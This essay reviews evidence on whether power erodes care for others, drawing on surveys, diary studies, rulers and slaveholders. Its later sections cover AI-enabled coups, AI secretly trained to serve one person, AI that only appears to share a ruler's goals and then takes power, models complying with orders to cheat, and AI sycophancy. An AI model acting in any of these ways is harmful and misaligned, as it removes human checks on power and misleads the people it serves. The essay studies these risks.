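Panel surveys question the same people repeatedly, so researchers can check what managers were like before their promotion. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Can Becoming a Leader Change Your Personality?*, used surveys with waves about ten years apart in the United States and four in Australia. They identified people who were ordinary employees in one wave, supervised others by the next, and still did so in the one after. They matched each new leader with up to two people of similar age, sex, education, income and personality who never became supervisors.

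The new leaders became more conscientious, meaning more organized and dependable. Li and colleagues think leaders behave more conscientiously to keep up with a heavier workload, and after some years this becomes a habit. In the Australian data, rising job demands statistically accounted for the change. If this explanation is right, the change came from the work that goes with the role and had little to do with control over other people.

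The most important result for empathy is that Li and colleagues found no reliable change in the other four major personality traits, about which they had made no prediction. One of these is agreeableness, which both surveys measure by asking people how well words such as "sympathetic" and "warm" describe them. This is the closest thing to a long-run test of whether ordinary promotion makes people less caring, and it gives no sign that it does. The American sample was small enough to miss a moderate change, but a simple comparison of groups the size of the Australian ones would have a good chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.17 standard deviations or more.

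However, people rated themselves, and a supervisor who has become callous may not notice it. The researchers also included only people who kept their positions. Suppose promotion makes one supervisor in ten so unpleasant that the firm demotes her within a few years. She would not be in the sample, and the remaining supervisors would look unharmed by power.

Eva Asselmann, Elke Holst and Jule Specht (2022) used an annual German survey to track people before and after they became leaders. *First risk-prone, then self-confident*, an article in the magazine of the Berlin science park Adlershof, describes their results. In the five years before promotion, future leaders became more extraverted, more willing to take risks and more convinced that they controlled their own lives. After promotion, almost all of these traits declined again, and only self-confidence grew. The German leaders also became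 less conscientious, which contradicts the American and Australian results.

Because people can change before they are promoted, before-and-after comparisons can mislead. Someone who wants to be a manager may spend several years speaking up in meetings and volunteering for risky projects, then relax once she has the job. If researchers measured her only in the year before promotion and again five years later, they would find that she had become more withdrawn and might wrongly conclude that power caused the change.

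In *Refuting the Cliché of the Distrustful Manager*, Hommelhoff and Richter (2016) used the same German survey and found that managers were more trusting than other people because trusting people were more likely to become managers. Their trust did not systematically fall after promotion. Trusting people means expecting them to behave well, which isn't the same as caring what happens to them. But the result counts a little against Kipnis's theory, since managers who came to think less of their workers might also become less trusting in general.

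| Survey | Sample | Change after promotion |
|---|---|---|
| United States (Li and colleagues) | 90 new leaders, 161 others | More conscientious (0.37 standard deviations). No reliable change in agreeableness. |
| Australia (Li and colleagues) | 431 new leaders, 818 others | More conscientious (0.12). No reliable change in agreeableness. |
| Germany (Asselmann, Holst and Specht) | About 2,700 new leaders, 34,000 others | Less extraverted, less willing to take risks and less conscientious, but more self-confident. |
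| Germany (Hommelhoff and Richter) | 32,926 people answered questions about trust, and 924 provided behavioral data | No systematic fall in trust. |

In the German survey, however, people who became leaders reported being angry more often afterwards, by about 0.15 standard deviations, although the difference shrank over the following years. Their working hours followed a similar pattern, so tiredness may explain the anger better than power does.

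These surveys cover supervisors who have bosses of their own and can be sued, demoted or ignored. They are good evidence that ordinary workplace authority doesn't gradually make most people cold, at least by their own account. They can't show what would happen if nobody could demote the supervisor.

### Ten days of feeling more powerful

Diary studies cover a shorter period but measure more directly how people treat each other. Foulk, Lanaj and colleagues (2018), in *Heavy is the head that wears the crown*, studied 116 leaders in fields such as engineering, medicine and banking over ten workdays. On days when the researchers prompted them to feel powerful, the leaders reported behaving more abusively and being treated more rudely by coworkers.

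Because this study compares the same people on different days, selection can't explain the difference. But the leaders' feeling of power varied while their real power stayed the same. The prompts and self-reports could also produce demand effects. A manager who has just thought about her own power may be more likely to remember, or admit to, a sharp remark.

Leaders who scored high on agreeableness were far less likely to be abusive, even after a prompt, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Mean Bosses Make Themselves Miserable, Too*. Leaders who had been abusive had trouble relaxing at home and felt less competent and respected, which Foulk calls "something of a 'hangover'". This discomfort suggests many of them still cared how they treated people, or at least how people saw them.

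The study lasted ten days, which is too short to show whether the effect builds up. If the effect of the prompts wears off overnight, a manager could be unpleasant on thousands of days over a career and still be the same person when she retires. But if abusive behavior becomes a habit, she could end up much worse.

### Politicians and dictators

Elections can come close to assigning power at random. Raymond Fisman, Florian Schulz and Vikrant Vig (2014) compared winners of Indian elections with the runners-up, using the assets that candidates must disclose. The winners' assets grew about 3 to 5 percentage points faster per year. Runners-up also wanted office and often came close to winning it, so this comparison removes much of the selection problem. But it measures enrichment, and politicians can get richer because they have more opportunities, without any change in their conscience. Having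 more options may have had the same effect on the leaders in the Swiss experiments.

Dictators have no runners-up whose disclosed assets can be compared with theirs. In *The Dictator Effect*, Kostadis Papaioannou and Jan Luiten van Zanden (2015) looked instead at how countries do the longer a dictator stays in office. They found that long rule was bad for economic development, particularly in young states in Africa and the Near East.

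Economic growth is a poor measure of how much rulers care about their people, so this finding is weaker evidence that power corrupts than it is often taken to be. A dictator who loves his people can still ruin them with bad farming policy, and a brutal one can raise growth by hiring good economists. Comparing new dictators with long-serving ones can also mislead, because some are overthrown before they can serve long. Suppose ten dictators take power, five harsh and five mild, and none ever changes. Over twenty years, rivals overthrow four of the mild ones and one of the harsh ones. The share of harsh rulers rises from half to four fifths, so long rule will appear to make dictators harsher. The bias can also run the other way if the worst rulers provoke their own overthrow.

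Comparing each ruler with his own early years would help, but a country's problems also change over twenty years. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) partly avoided this problem by studying 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the state of the economy. Growth often changed after an autocrat died, which shows that individual autocrats matter, but not that they had changed in office. One could extend the method by comparing deaths early and late in a reign. If long rule makes autocrats worse, countries should gain more from losing a long-serving autocrat than from losing a new one.

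### Diagnosing rulers from a distance

In *Why Tyrants Go Too Far* (2002), the political scientist Betty Glad argued that Hitler, Stalin and Saddam Hussein were malignant narcissists, people who combine grandiosity with cruelty and suspicion. Their skill at deceiving and intimidating others helped them win power. Once they had it and nobody could restrain them, the same traits led to pointless cruelty, delusion and reckless wars.

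In Glad's account, these men cared little for others before they gained power, and power made their conduct worse. Hitler, for example, set out much of his program in *Mein Kampf* years before he took office, so power is an unlikely explanation for his wanting to carry it out. Because Glad chose men who had gone too far, her cases don't show how often power has this effect.

David Owen, a physician and former British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson went further in a 2009 paper in the journal *Brain*, proposing that some leaders acquire a "hubris syndrome" in office. They listed 14 symptoms, including a messianic manner, contempt for advice, and a belief that only history or God can judge the leader. A diagnosis requires at least three, including at least one of the five that don't belong to any established personality disorder. They thought that Margaret Thatcher,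 Tony Blair and George W. Bush, among others, had developed it. The syndrome typically appears after some time in power and fades when the leader leaves office, which would distinguish it from a lifelong personality trait.

The 14 symptoms of hubris syndrome don't include indifference to suffering. A leader could have most of them and still grieve over the casualties of a war, while being convinced that history will prove the war right. Contempt for other people's advice is a failure to listen rather than a lack of care, though it can do as much damage. So even if hubris syndrome exists, it isn't evidence that power reduces compassion.

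There are also good reasons to doubt the diagnosis. The American Psychiatric Association considers it unethical for psychiatrists to give a professional opinion on public figures they haven't examined. Owen and Davidson also worked from biographies and the public record, and they knew how each story ended. Because the invasion of Iraq went badly, the confidence Blair and Bush showed beforehand now looks like a symptom, but biographers might have called it resolve if the invasion had gone well.

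A fairer test would have people judge a leader's early and late speeches without knowing which were which. In 2014, Peter Garrard and three colleagues, one of them Owen, did something similar by using a computer to analyze words that Thatcher, Blair and John Major had spoken in office. Blair used "I", "me" and "sure" more often as his years in office went by. This method avoids hindsight and compares each leader's language with their own earlier language. But the study covers only three people, and the change in Blair's language could also reflect that a prime minister has more of his own decisions to defend after a decade in office.

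### Why a ruler can get worse without caring less

Robert Mugabe is a common example of a liberator ruined by power. He spent about ten years in detention under white minority rule in Rhodesia, won an election in 1980, and spoke generously of reconciliation with his former enemies. By the time the army removed him in 2017, he had presided over rigged elections, torture and economic collapse. His 37 years in power may have destroyed his concern for other people, but there are at least five other explanations, and most of them apply to other rulers too.

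Robert Mugabe may never have been as conciliatory as he seemed in 1980. In early 1983, less than three years after he took office, his government sent an army brigade into Matabeleland, where his main rival had most of his support. Soldiers killed thousands of civilians, perhaps as many as 20,000. If power changed Mugabe, it did so very quickly. A simpler explanation is that the guerrilla war had favored leaders who were prepared to kill their opponents, and that reconciliation served his interests in 1980.

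Mugabe may have believed from the start that his party had a right to rule because it had won the war. A person with that belief will behave well while he is winning elections and badly once he starts to lose them, as Mugabe did after 2000, even though his views haven't changed.

Fear may have made him more brutal. He faced real rivals and a hostile South Africa in the 1980s, and later he had reason to think that losing office would mean prison. Managers at Chinese banks showed a similar pattern on a much smaller scale. In a ten-day diary study, they were more abusive when they worried about losing their jobs, apparently because the worry made them want power more.

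Age is another possible explanation. Mugabe was 56 when he took office and 93 when he lost it. Many people become more rigid over 37 years, even without holding power.

Flattery can also keep rulers from learning about the harm they cause. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials reported huge harvests that did not exist, and the state took grain from people who were starving. But Mao Zedong was partly responsible for his own ignorance. When his defense minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the policy in 1959, Mao purged him, and other officials learned to keep quiet. Flattery is an effect of power, so power can make rulers worse in this way without making them care less. The way to tell whether a ruler cares less or is only misinformed is to look at how he responds when bad news does get through.

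All five could be true of Mugabe at once, along with a real loss of concern for others. His career is still evidence that a promising start is a poor guarantee of good rule later. It can't show what power did to him, because nobody knows what he would have been like at 80 if he had never held it.

### Rulers who improved

Power may not always erode care for others. The Roman historian Tacitus wrote in his *Histories* that people had doubts about Vespasian before he became emperor in AD 69, but that he was the only emperor up to that time who changed for the better.

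Tacitus admits in the same work that his own career began under Vespasian, so he had a reason to be grateful. The remark is also an odd counterexample, because it implies that Tacitus thought none of the eight earlier emperors had improved. Vespasian had also come to power by winning a civil war, and as a new ruler without a famous family, he needed to seem better than his predecessors.

Vespasian's son Titus is a similar case. He had a reputation for cruelty as commander of his father's guard, then became one of Rome's most popular emperors. He ruled for only about two years, and the later historian Cassius Dio wondered whether he had really changed or had just died before he could do anything wrong. Rulers who die early may look better than they would have after more years in power.

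The Indian emperor Ashoka conquered Kalinga in about 261 BC. He then had inscriptions carved in rock that describe his remorse for the killing and deportation of its people, and his new commitment to their welfare. His remorse is closer to a change in compassion than anything Tacitus reports. However, Ashoka controlled what the inscriptions said, and he doesn't offer in them to give Kalinga back.

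If the ancient accounts of Vespasian and Ashoka are roughly right, power does not make every ruler worse. But their cases can't be used to estimate how often rulers improve, since historians remember them partly because they were unusual.

Tacitus also shows how hard it is to tell whether power has changed someone, even with a whole life to look at. In the *Annals*, he has a senator say that supreme power had transformed the emperor Tiberius, despite all his experience. A few pages later, Tacitus writes in his own summary that Tiberius behaved worse each time he lost someone he had feared or respected, until he had no shame or fear left and followed his own nature. The same facts fit both the senator's view that power changed Tiberius and Tacitus's view that it revealed him.

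### Slaveholders

Slaveholders had nearly absolute power over a few people, and many had not sought it. Their power was far greater than that of any manager or person assigned to lead in an experiment. An owner could beat, starve or sell another human being with little fear of the law.

In *Notes on the State of Virginia*, written in the 1780s, Thomas Jefferson described how slaveholders' power shaped white children. They watched their parents rage at slaves, then treated the slaves' children the same way. He thought that anyone "who can retain his manners and morals undepraved by such circumstances" must be a prodigy. Jefferson had owned slaves since he was young, so his criticism applied to his own class and, by implication, to himself. Understanding the danger evidently didn't free him from it, since he kept owning people until he died.

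But Jefferson was mostly describing how children grow up. A boy who learns cruelty at five has no adult character yet for power to corrupt, and he would have learned it from his father's example even if he had never given an order himself. The best account of power changing an adult is by Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland and published his *Narrative* in 1845.

Douglass was about eight when his owner's family sent him to Baltimore to live with Hugh and Sophia Auld. Sophia never legally owned him, but she had daily control over him. She had earned her living as a weaver before her marriage and had never had a slave under her control. Douglass remembered her as a warm, tender-hearted woman who fed the hungry and cried over other people's troubles. She disliked it when he cringed in front of her, and she began teaching him to read. When her husband found out, he told her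 that reading would make a slave unmanageable. She stopped the lessons and in time became even more determined than her husband to keep Douglass from reading, rushing at him in fury if she saw him with a newspaper. "The fatal poison of irresponsible power was already in her hands," he wrote, meaning power that she answered to nobody for.

Sophia Auld is a single case, but hers separates the effect of power from other causes better than the careers of Mugabe, Tiberius or Blair. She hadn't competed for her power, so ambition and selection explain little. She had no rivals and no realistic fear of overthrow. She was young and changed within a few years at most, so age is an unlikely cause. Douglass, who was subject to her power, observed her closely before and after the change. He also describes a loss of care itself, which the personality surveys and the growth figures don't measure directly.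 He thought slavery had taken away her kindness in general, not only toward him.

His account has limits as evidence. He formed his first impression of her as a child, and he wrote almost twenty years later to persuade readers that slavery was evil. As an abolitionist, he also had reason to choose the mistress who changed most. But his description of her early kindness makes him more credible, because a writer who only wanted to condemn slaveholders could have made her cruel from the beginning.

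Sophia Auld's power over Frederick Douglass is harder to separate from everything that came with it. Her husband told her how to treat Douglass, and her neighbors would have agreed with him. The family benefited from keeping Douglass enslaved, which gave her a motive to believe that he deserved no better. Douglass was also growing from a small boy into a teenager who could read, which made him harder for the Aulds to control. He says that she needed practice before she could treat him as less than human, which fits ordinary learning better than an instant response to power. If her husband had encouraged the reading lessons, she might have gone on teaching Douglass while holding the same power over him.

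## What AI would change in a ruler's situation

Mugabe ruled for 37 years with the army's support and lost office when the army turned against him. Under AI-enabled rule, the army would consist of machines built to obey the ruler. Nobody has ruled this way, so everything below about such a ruler is hypothetical. The scenario is relevant to whether power corrupts because it would simultaneously remove several of the conditions that seem to restrain powerful people.

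### Rule without human cooperation

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how such rule could arise. It was published by Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI. The three note that even dictators rely on people who can refuse to cooperate. Soldiers supply force, civil servants carry out decisions, and workers produce the wealth that pays for both. If a president loses an election and orders troops to surround parliament, a general has to pass on the order and several hundred soldiers have to follow it. If enough of them stay in their barracks, the president has to leave office. But nobody in the chain can refuse if the troops are robots trained to put the president's orders first.

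The report describes three ways a small group could get this kind of control. A leader could openly demand that government and military AI obey him personally. The head of an AI company could secretly train its systems to serve him, and those systems could then build the same loyalty into their successors. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup, design weapons or break into other people's systems.

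A coup leader might still need human supporters at first, but Forethought points out that he could later replace even his closest allies with AI. This would be a bigger change for him than no longer depending on the public, because a dictator usually has the most reason to listen to his inner circle.

Ordinary people would lose leverage as well. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, Hadshar argues that strikes and uprisings would achieve little if machines did all the work and all the fighting. Governments would also lose a selfish reason to look after people, which is that healthy citizens work more productively, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. For example, a ruler who cares only about revenue would fund a $1 billion vaccination campaign that brings in $3 billion in extra taxes over the following decade. If AI produced all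 the revenue, the campaign would bring in nothing, and only a ruler who cared whether people got sick would fund it.

### Reasons to doubt the scenario

AI may not become capable enough to replace the people a ruler depends on, or may not for a long time. Forethought assumes systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design, together with robots that can replace soldiers and manual workers. In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, leading AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047. In the same survey, however, the date for a 50 percent chance of automating all occupations was 2116. Answers that far apart make the survey a poor guide to when a ruler could do without people.

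Even very capable AI would not necessarily belong to one person. Several companies or countries might continue to have similarly capable AI, especially if using AI to improve AI speeds up progress less than some people expect. Voters, courts, journalists and rival politicians would lose out if one person used AI to rule, so they have good reasons to prevent it while they still can. Forethought expects pressure to make military AI follow the law, and recommends that governments buy it from several suppliers so that no one person can direct enough of it to stage a coup.

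AI systems that only appeared to share the ruler's goals might also take power for themselves after his coup succeeded. A ruler who understood this would have reason to fear them, much as emperors feared their guards.

A ruler's AI-enabled control could also remain incomplete for many years. He might replace his soldiers but still need a few thousand engineers, or face foreign states that could defeat him. In laboratory experiments, Handgraaf and colleagues found that allocators offered less to recipients with a little power than to recipients with none. If people behave the same way outside the laboratory, this intermediate stage could be worse for the ruler's subjects than a final stage in which they have no power.

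### What the ruler would experience

Social distance theory predicts that someone who needs nobody will make little effort to understand other people. A ruler who replaced his officials with AI that obeyed at once would also lose the information that their reluctance gives him. When a colonel hesitates to fire on a crowd, the ruler learns that a person he trusts thinks the order is wrong. Even if he ignores this, he has to think about the order for a little longer.

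Nobody could make him justify his conduct either, and accountability is one of the better-supported restraints on powerful people in the experiments. He might also stop fearing overthrow, but whether that would make him gentler is disputed.

A ruler's reign could last much longer than the periods psychologists have studied, and 80,000 Hours notes that a government run by AI could keep acting on his values after he dies. The effect on his subjects would depend on whether the AI acts on his earlier or later values. Suppose he cares about his subjects at 50 but has stopped caring by 80. If the AI follows his current wishes, they will suffer from the change. If he gave it irrevocable instructions at 50 to protect them, they would be much safer.

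Earlier rulers could bind themselves only with laws that other people had to enforce. AI might give a ruler a stronger way to protect people from his own corruption. However, he would have to see the danger in time, and if he bound himself at 50, he would also make his mistakes at that age permanent. Hadshar gives the example of the Victorians or the Romans turning their moral blind spots into lasting policy.

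Experiments on ordinary people apply more directly to two other parts of the scenario, in which the ruler gives orders to machines and takes advice from them.

### Telling a machine to cheat

People may find it easier to do wrong through a machine because they don't have to do it themselves, or even spell out what they want. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this with die rolls in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). Participants saw ten rolls in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so reporting a one as a six earned them an extra five cents.

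The first study randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine report them. The groups with a machine differed in how they instructed it.

| How the participant gave instructions | Honest participants | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the rolls without a machine | About 95% | 90–98% |
| Wrote a rule for what to report after each possible roll | About 75% | 67–81% |
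| Chose example data to train the machine, showing honest reports, some cheating or all sixes | About 50% | 43–60% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% | 8–19% |

Honesty fell most when people could set a goal and leave the method to the machine. Köbis and colleagues think this is because a vague instruction spares people the discomfort of telling the machine to lie. A second study with 801 people had very similar results, but its participants chose whether to delegate, so those who did may have differed from those who didn't.

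The size of the drop is harder to interpret, and it doesn't show that the dial turned four honest people in five into deliberate cheats. If only the "maximize accuracy" end counted as honest, someone who picked one of the dial's seven settings at random would be counted as honest about 14 percent of the time, almost exactly what the researchers found. A person could also have chosen the middle as a reasonable-sounding compromise, without thinking of it as cheating. The main findings did hold when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories, so the effect isn't just a result of how they counted.

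In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both machine and human agents. They were not clearly more likely to ask machines to cheat than to ask humans. In a fourth study, people reported earnings subject to a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted machines to declare 83 percent of their income and humans to declare 85 percent.

So the vagueness of the instruction seems to matter more than whether a machine receives it. Rulers have always been able to give vague orders, as when a king tells his police chief to "keep the capital quiet" and doesn't ask how. On this evidence, AI would do little to make him more willing to give such an order, except perhaps by giving him more ways to set a goal without describing the method.

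The human and AI agents differed much more in their responses. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 95 percent in the die task and 60 percent in the tax task. In the die task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied 98 percent of the time, and Llama 3.3 79 percent.

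Differences in obedience compound when an order needs several approvals. If three officials each have to approve an illegal arrest, and each independently agrees 40 percent of the time, the arrest will go ahead about 6 percent of the time. With three machines that each comply 95 percent of the time, it will go ahead about 86 percent of the time. Real officials obey more often than in this example, because they fear punishment and see their colleagues obeying. But some still refuse, and a ruler has to consider that before giving the order.

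Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity was less effective than an explicit prohibition on misreporting die rolls. The prohibition worked best when it came right after the participant's own instructions. Newer models may refuse more often, but that would help little against a ruler who could train his own models or remove the prohibition.

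These results concern what people do through machines and don't show that delegation makes anyone care less. Participants' reports of their moral emotions afterwards showed no clear pattern, so it isn't certain that people who delegated felt less guilty. The experiments also didn't include a choice between watching harm happen and keeping it out of sight. A ruler whose drones kill people in a distant province may never see a body, but the drones have cameras, and he could look if he wanted to. His predecessors often had to rely on reports from the officers who had done the killing.

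### Advisers that flatter

Mao's officials were afraid to give him bad news. An AI adviser has no career or family to protect, so it could in principle give a ruler more honest advice than any minister. But it could also tell him what he wants to hear, because AI tends to flatter and agree with its users, which researchers call sycophancy.

The best-known experiments on how AI sycophancy affects people are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). In one, 800 Americans each recalled a real conflict, such as a time they had excluded someone, and discussed it with an AI for eight turns. One version of the AI took the participant's side, and the other disapproved of what they had done.

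People who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to apologize, make things better or change their own behavior, by 0.49 points (interval 0.22 to 0.75). The effects were larger in two experiments with 1,605 people who imagined themselves in someone else's conflict. When people wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent apologized or admitted fault after receiving disapproval, compared with 50 percent after receiving flattery. The flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain the results.

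In one of the imagined-conflict experiments, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a human had written the reply. The reply affected their judgment about as much as it did when participants thought it came from an AI. A flattering courtier might therefore do as much harm as a flattering machine. But courtiers get tired, compete with one another and sometimes lose their nerve, while an AI can agree with the ruler at any hour for as long as he lives.

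All three experiments lack a neutral group, the same weakness as studies that compare recalled power only with recalled powerlessness. In the live chat, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025 preprint) told the disapproving AI to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable." Hearing this for eight turns would make many people more apologetic. That could explain some or all of the gap between the groups, and flattery itself may have little effect. The researchers considered a neutral version but found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

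In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a flattering AI with a version whose replies had the approving language removed. In a study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering AI did not make participants blame the other person more or take that person's perspective less.

The largest study in the project randomly assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI, for three weeks. Those with an AI were asked to have twelve conversations with it about personal decisions. Compared with the neutral AI, flattery had no detectable effect on intellectual humility (0.01 standard deviations) or on whether people rated themselves above average (0.06). People with the flattering AI were more certain of their views than those with the challenging AI, but not clearly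 more certain than those with the neutral one. This fits the suspicion that disapproval produced much of the gap in the earlier experiments.

Both sets of results could be right, because someone can understand why a friend is hurt without feeling any need to apologize. The three-week study did not measure willingness to repair a conflict. Two of the original researchers also worked on the later project, and no independent team seems to have repeated the original experiments.

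Three weeks with a flattering AI left people slightly less satisfied with their social lives than three weeks with a neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7). Those with the flattering AI felt almost as well understood by it as by the people around them, but they did not spend less time with others. A ruler who no longer needs anyone's company might spend less time with people who argue with him, since they would offer little that his machines don't.

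People may be influenced by an AI's flattery even when they know that it flatters. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a flattering AI, and some of them saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning made people trust the AI a little less, but it did not reliably make them less sure that they were right or more willing to repair a conflict. Because everyone talked to a flattering AI, the experiment can't show how much the flattery itself influenced them.

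### How much current AI flatters

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time on average.

That number may reflect poor judgment as much as flattery. Every post had a guilty verdict, so a model could err only in favor of the post's author, and one that answered at random would have sided with the author about half the time. Better evidence comes from ordinary requests for advice, where the models approved of what people had done considerably more often than human advisers did.

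The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, and newer models do very well on the simpler tests of sycophancy. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper on ethical reasoning in AI, tested four recent models for sycophancy, including whether they would accept a false premise or take back an answer when the user objected. Only about 3 of 720 responses were sycophantic. The paper attributes this to the tests having become too easy, so a low score doesn't show that flattery has disappeared.

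Subtler flattery, such as approving of a user's conduct or accepting a one-sided account of a quarrel, is harder to measure and can depend on how people access the model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared the public chat interfaces of four newer systems, including ChatGPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the versions that programmers use. Test results for one version may not apply to the other.

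The average commercial model matters less for a ruler than the one he chooses. When 500 people in the project with the neutral AI tried flattering, neutral and challenging styles without labels, 55 percent most wanted to continue with the flattering one, and many of them said it understood them best. The other 45 percent preferred a neutral or challenging AI. A ruler who wanted the truth could ask several independent systems to look for famine, torture or mistakes in his own plans, and none of them would need courage to report what it found.

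An AI would keep criticizing a ruler only as long as he wanted it to. Mao had to purge his defense minister to silence him, but a ruler who is tired of an AI's criticism can change its instructions in a few seconds without telling anyone.

### From ordinary users to a ruler

These experiments could overstate or understate how power would affect a ruler. The participants cheated for a few cents, and many people who would exaggerate a die roll would never order a killing. But the studies lasted minutes or weeks, too short to show what decades of obedience and praise might do. The participants also went back to friends and relatives who could contradict them, whereas a ruler might have nobody left who dared to.

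The conflicts in the flattery experiments were mostly between people who could hurt each other or walk away. Someone who refuses to apologize to a friend may lose the friend, but a ruler loses nothing by refusing to apologize to a village. He may already have so little reason to make amends that flattery hardly changes his behavior, though it could still help him believe that he had nothing to apologize for.

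Machines often carry out instructions that many people refuse. This finding applies most directly to a ruler because it depends more on the machine than on who gives the order, but it concerns how much harm he could do and only indirectly whether he would stop caring. Vague instructions also make wrongdoing easier, and this probably applies to rulers too, since people behave similarly when they delegate to other people. The evidence on flattery is weaker because, on some measures, the effects shrink or disappear when flattering AI is compared with neutral AI.

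None of these experiments gave people power over others and then measured whether using AI changed how much they cared about them. Researchers could test this on a small scale by giving volunteers control over other people's pay for several months, randomly assigning some to act through human assistants who may object and others through an AI that always complies. At the end, every volunteer would divide money in person, without an assistant. If those who had used the AI were less generous, this would suggest that using it had changed how much they cared about others, not just what they could do unopposed.

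## Whether secure, unchecked power would make a ruler worse or better

A ruler with obedient AI might have no rivals to fear, no followers to keep loyal and no advisers with reasons to lie to him. Some writers on AI think he would become kinder, because they attribute most of the cruelty blamed on power to fear, scarcity and bad information. Others think he would lose his last reasons to consider anyone else.

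### The case for improvement

Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety, made the optimistic case in a 2026 debate with a user called cousin_it on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. For about a month they exchanged drafts and revised them in response to each other's arguments. They published when both agreed to stop revising, though they still disagreed.

Herd accepts that power and cruelty have gone together in history, but he blames the competition for power. Most monarchs risked death or torture for themselves and their families if they lost power. He thinks secure power "probably purifies". He assumes that most people wish others more good than harm, and argues that their behavior, and in the long run their character, depends largely on how safe they feel. A ruler with an honest, superintelligent adviser and no rivals would be safer than anyone has ever been, so he expects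 an average, mildly kind person in that position to behave better at first and gradually become a better person.

Herd thinks greed and ignorance have killed far more people than malice. He says Russian nobles treated their serfs worst when facing financial ruin, though he adds that everything he knows about the period comes from asking AI models. His example of ignorance is a Soviet regional party chief who promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production, had so many animals slaughtered that he crippled production for years, and later killed himself. A ruler with superintelligent AI could be rich without taking anything from anyone, and could find out the truth by asking.

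Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 percent if one powerful person controls such an AI for as long as he likes. His main exception is a person whose sadism outweighs his empathy, who might never improve even with safety and information. He puts the chance that someone like this takes control at 1 to 10 percent. The two ranges add up to 100 percent, which leaves no room for other failures he lists, such as a well-meaning ruler who makes a huge moral mistake and never corrects it. But he also writes that psychological research supports his thesis only indirectly, and that the question is too uncertain to bet the future on. He would prefer that nobody build such an AI yet, and his only defense of giving it to one person is that this may be safer than giving everyone an AI that can invent new weapons.

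Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, thinks that anyone who seizes control of the world is likely to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. But he argues that such people often harm others to get something else, and that a world leader with advanced technology and abundant resources has less to gain from doing so. Such a leader might therefore act more morally once his position was safe.

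This claim is about conduct, since a manipulative man with nothing left to gain from manipulation may leave people alone without caring about them any more than before. Davidson also points out that some people harm others out of sadism or revenge, motives that wealth and safety do not remove. He presents the piece as a rough research note and leans towards thinking that a human who seized the world would be worse than an AI that did.

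### How well the premises hold up

Research on insecure bosses suggests that fear makes powerful people harsher, but removing the fear may not be enough to make them behave well. The leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' Swiss experiments had no punishment to fear, yet many still broke a norm they had endorsed. Frederick Douglass watched Sophia Auld become cruel even though she had no rivals.

Herd could answer that the Swiss leaders took money and the Auld family profited from slavery, while a ruler who already had everything would have no such motive. That reply is fair, so these cases are evidence against the idea that security alone improves people, but much weaker evidence about security combined with abundance. Nobody has studied people who have security, abundance and complete power over others.

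Herd also believes that happy or fulfilled people almost never abuse those in their power. The meta-analysis by Sabey and colleagues gives some reason for doubt, since it linked power to positive emotion as well as to aggression and sexual harassment. It doesn't show that the same people were both cheerful and aggressive, but if approach/inhibition theory is right, one person could well be both.

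Herd's word "purifies" depends most on the premise that character changes a great deal with circumstances. If it does, it can change for better or worse. The surveys that followed new supervisors for years found no reliable change in agreeableness, so they support neither Herd nor his critics, and none of those supervisors held secure power. If Yudkowsky is right that people evolved to exploit power once they have it, holding power would cause the change, and security wouldn't prevent it. As a partial test, researchers could measure how judges treat powerless defendants before and after they receive life tenure, and compare them with judges who still have to win elections. If security improves people, the tenured judges should become more considerate over the years.

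### The case for erosion

According to cousin_it, how a ruler treats his subjects depends mostly on how much more power he has than they do. The main example is Leopold II, king of the Belgians and also ruler of the Congo. Leopold treated the Belgians well and the Congolese horribly during the same years, so his temperament can't explain the difference.

Comparing Leopold II's treatment of Belgians and Congolese is a good way to rule out a selection effect, because the ruler is the same. But the size of the power gap wasn't the only difference, since Belgium also had a parliament and a constitution, and the Congo had rubber. Herd cites him as an example of greed. Separating the effect of power from that of greed would require a ruler with unchecked power and nothing to gain from his subjects. The treatment of Native Americans, another of cousin_it's examples, comes a little closer because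 the early United States didn't need their labor, though it did want their land.

Cousin_it grants that an AI-assisted ruler would not need to exploit anyone and could easily spare something for his favorite creatures, but asks why those would be ordinary people, with all their faults. The ruler could create beings he liked better, or keep some people and discard the rest.

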